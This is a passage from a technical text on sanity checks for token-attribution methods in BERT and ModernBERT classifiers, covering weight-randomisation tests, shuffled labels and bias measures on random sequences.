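Zafar and colleagues seem too harsh in counting this as a failure of the attribution methods, since a faithful method should find whatever tokens a random head responds to. But the results show why an ablation curve needs the untrained baseline recommended earlier.

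### Counting sign changes

Pham and colleagues reset the classification layer of three BERT classifiers for SST2 and three for e-SNLI, then counted how many tokens changed sign:

| | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign changes, SST2 | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Sign changes, e-SNLI | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Average change in score, SST2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in score, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

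They treat higher values as better because a method should respond to the classifier. That is reasonable for the size of the change, but not for the share of signs that change. If the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, and positive and negative scores were equally common, half the signs would change. A figure of 71% indicates a partial reversal, so on SST2 the new signs were closer to being independent of the old ones for input marginalisation than for leave-one-out.

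The size of the change better supports their conclusion that input marginalisation is less sensitive to the classifier. On e-SNLI, both methods' original scores had an average size of 0.15, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the gap between 0.26 and 0.16.

### Objections to the weight test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight test and ablation tests rank methods very differently. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the weight test for image classifiers. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in an ablation test that replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies.

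One reason is that noisy methods pass easily. Binder and colleagues prove that random, unrelated maps achieve close to the best possible result on structural similarity, so a random-number generator would also pass.

The effect on an ordinary correlation is easy to calculate. If r is the correlation between two runs of the method on the trained model, r′ is the same for the reset model, and the noise is independent, then

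$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \sqrt{r\, r'}\; \rho_{\text{true}}$$

If LIME uses too few samples, so that r and r′ are both 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Running LIME twice on each model reveals the problem. Gradients are the same on every run, so the analyst would have to add slight noise to the embeddings instead.

The network itself may also change less than the test assumes. When an analyst resets only the top layers, large activations from the trained layers below still tend to dominate. Suppose the large activations are at least K times as big as the small ones, and γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. With random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, and given that the large activations make a positive total contribution, Binder and colleagues show that the probability of the small ones contributing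 more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}$$

For equal numbers and K = 5, this is 6%. With ten times as many small activations it rises to 18%.

Residual connections, also called skip connections, preserve information too. They make the output approximately the sum of a part that depends on the reset weights and a part that doesn't:

$$f(x) \approx A(x;\, \theta_{\text{reset}}) + B(x)$$

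Randomising one layer's weights can leave part of a network's computation intact, and a faithful explanation of that part shouldn't change. In ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, the class scores before and after a one-layer reset were still clearly correlated. The same concern applies to BERT, which has two skip connections in every layer. An analyst should record how much the classifier's outputs changed at each stage, because attribution scores that stay similar are a bad sign only if the outputs changed.

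Absolute values cause another problem. Integrated gradients went from failing the original test to passing it when researchers kept the signs.

The result of a randomisation check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check. A text version could join two reviews and train one classifier to predict the sentiment of the first and another to predict the sentiment of the second. The advantage is that this compares two working models instead of a working one and a broken one.

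Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only as a pass-or-fail check for whether randomisation affects the scores, not to rank the methods that pass. Their advice also applies to the text results, so the difference between 50% and 29% in the overlap table is weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, resets all the weights at once, with five random seeds, and compares the explanations with the model's input as well as with each other. The comparison with the input is a useful control because an explanation that resembles the input both before and after the reset may only reproduce it. For text, the analyst could correlate the scores with embedding length and token frequency before and after the reset.

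### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two changes to the weight test. Both avoid resetting layers from the top down, so trained lower layers can't keep passing on learned information.

Smooth MPRT (MPRT is short for model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise before comparing. It adds slight random noise to the input N times, averages the scores for each model, and measures the similarity of the averages:

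$$q = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \hat e_k\Big)$$

where $e_k$ and $\hat e_k$ are the scores from the trained and reset models. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50. With averaging, gradient methods looked considerably worse than in the original test, which supports the view that noise had flattered them.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between scores. It resets the whole model once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

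$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

The scores go into a histogram, and $p_b$ is the share that falls into bin b. A 20-token text with 18 scores in one bin and one in each of two others has ξ = 0.39. If the reset spreads the scores evenly over five bins, ξ rises to 1.61 and q is 3.1. A positive q counts in the method's favour, because a random model should produce a less informative explanation.

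On text, this measure can miss a change in which token gets the highest score. If the reset moves the one large score from "likes" to [SEP], the histogram stays the same and q is 0, although the explanation has changed completely. A histogram of 20 token scores is also much rougher than one of thousands of pixel scores.

Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of each version of MPRT under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of image classifier and set of methods, the averages were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original. One of the new versions scored highest in every combination, but the improvement is small. Efficient MPRT also ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original ranking. All the attribution methods changed to some extent when the model was random, so they all pass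 the simple version of the test.

### Shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two image datasets and trained models until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The models had to memorise the examples, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The gradient maps changed substantially. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign but still showed the shape of the object.

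For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the integrated-gradients scores of a BERT classifier trained on random labels looked quite different from the original ones. But two common quality measures hardly changed, including infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict the effect of small changes to the input. This is reasonable, since scores can accurately describe a classifier that learned nonsense, but it means an analyst can't use such measures to detect that the labels were random.

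Shuffling removes real associations from common words more thoroughly than from rare ones. With shuffled labels in two balanced classes, the 180 occurrences of "spielberg" in the earlier example would be about 50% positive, give or take 4 points. A word that occurs in only four reviews has a one-in-eight chance of getting the same label in all four. A model that memorises may rely on that word, and a faithful method should report that reliance. Blaming the method for high scores on rare words therefore requires several different shuffles.

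The test is most useful for common tokens. If [SEP] has an enrichment ratio of 6 with the real labels and 5.5 with shuffled ones, its enrichment has little to do with sentiment. If the ratio for "spielberg" falls from 20 to 3, most of its enrichment depends on the labels.

### Sequences with nothing to learn

Kamp and colleagues, whose random sequences of full stops and commas came up earlier, removed the meaning of the text as well. They built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels:

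- **Words:** "table", "the" and the full stop, in random order and number.
- **Two marks:** full stops and commas, in random order and number.
- **Many marks:** a random ordering of different punctuation marks, each used once.

Each dataset had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each with different seeds, and the models performed at chance level on the test data, as they should. For every test sequence, they recorded which token got the highest attribution score, ignoring special tokens. Without bias, every position and every kind of token should get the highest score equally often.

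They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. For a given attribution method, P is the distribution of top tokens over positions or over kinds of token. The three bias measures are:

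- **Bias-cons:** the average distance between the distributions of two seeds. A high value means the seeds disagree.
- **Bias-agg:** the distance between the distribution pooled over all ten seeds and a uniform one.
- **Bias-attr:** the average distance between the method's pooled distribution and those of the other methods.

An analyst needs more than one of these measures. If full stops were always chosen with five seeds and commas with the other five, Bias-agg would be 0 because the opposite results cancel, while Bias-cons would be 0.56.

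These are the values of Bias-agg for position:

| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Two marks, BERT | Two marks, ModernBERT | Many marks, BERT | Many marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
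| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

And for kinds of token, which they call lexical bias:

| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Two marks, BERT | Two marks, ModernBERT | Many marks, BERT | Many marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
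| Partition SHAP | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

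The gradient's position bias is the most striking result. On ModernBERT with two marks, its top token was usually near the start of the sequence. If the whole excess fell on one position, a distance of 0.66 would mean that this position ranked first in about three quarters of the sequences, instead of the 5% expected without bias. Lexical biases on the same data were much milder. For example, the distance of 0.10 for integrated gradients corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38% between the two marks.

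ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average, but more lexical bias in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off. They had expected ModernBERT to have less position bias because it encodes the relative positions of tokens instead of learning a vector for each position. But the models also differ in size and training data, and two models are too few to establish a trade-off.

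These results suggest that the punctuation preferences found in natural language inference depend on the combination of model and method. On the word sequences, integrated gradients and gradient times input had lexical biases of only 0.03 and 0.02 with BERT, but 0.14 and 0.16 with ModernBERT. If the methods inherently favoured full stops, they should have done so with BERT too.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the method with the highest Bias-attr had the highest Bias-agg in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for kinds of token. They take this as a sign that a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be biased. However, the link is partly built in, because if most methods are close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will usually be furthest from the rest.

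It's also hard to blame the attribution method alone, because a model with nothing to learn still computes some function of its input, and that function may really be slightly more sensitive to the start of the sequence. Differences between methods on the same model show that the methods contribute, but they don't show which method is right.

### What the faithfulness measures missed

Kamp and colleagues found that neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness revealed the gradient's bias on the sequences of many marks. Both were 0.00 for the gradient on both models, and almost all the other values were within 0.02 of zero.

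As with redundant cues, zeros on both measures lead to contradictory conclusions, but here this happens because the classifier's probability hardly changes whatever is removed. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such zeros to check the model instead, because they indicate that it learned no accidental cue.

The zeros also suggest that the bias figures may exaggerate small preferences. If removing the top token changes almost nothing, its score may be tiny, and picking the highest of 20 tiny scores can make a trivial preference look like a large bias. A position effect of 0.01 would decide the ranking on random sequences but would barely matter next to a real cue with a score of 0.5. Reporting the size of the top scores would show whether this is happening.

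### The follow-up on natural text

For a more realistic test, Kamp and colleagues trained both models to detect statements about causes. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The data included every triple in all six orders, so the words stayed the same while their positions changed. Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98.

Without position bias, the top token should fall in each of the three sentences equally often. With BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts. ModernBERT had little bias on non-causal texts, with Bias-agg between 0.01 and 0.03. On causal texts, its Bias-agg ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. If the excess fell on one sentence, a Bias-agg of 0.11 would mean that sentence contained the top token about 45% of the time instead of 33%.

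These biases are much smaller than the gradient's on random sequences, as we would expect when there is a real signal. The texts are also redundant by design. Any one of three causal sentences could be enough for the label, so even a slight preference in the model can decide which of them gets the higher score. Deleting the first sentence from some copies and the last from others would help to show whether the bias comes from the model or the attribution method. If losing the last sentence lowers BERT's confidence more, the bias reflects a real preference in the model. If the two deletions have the same effect, it more likely comes from the attribution method.
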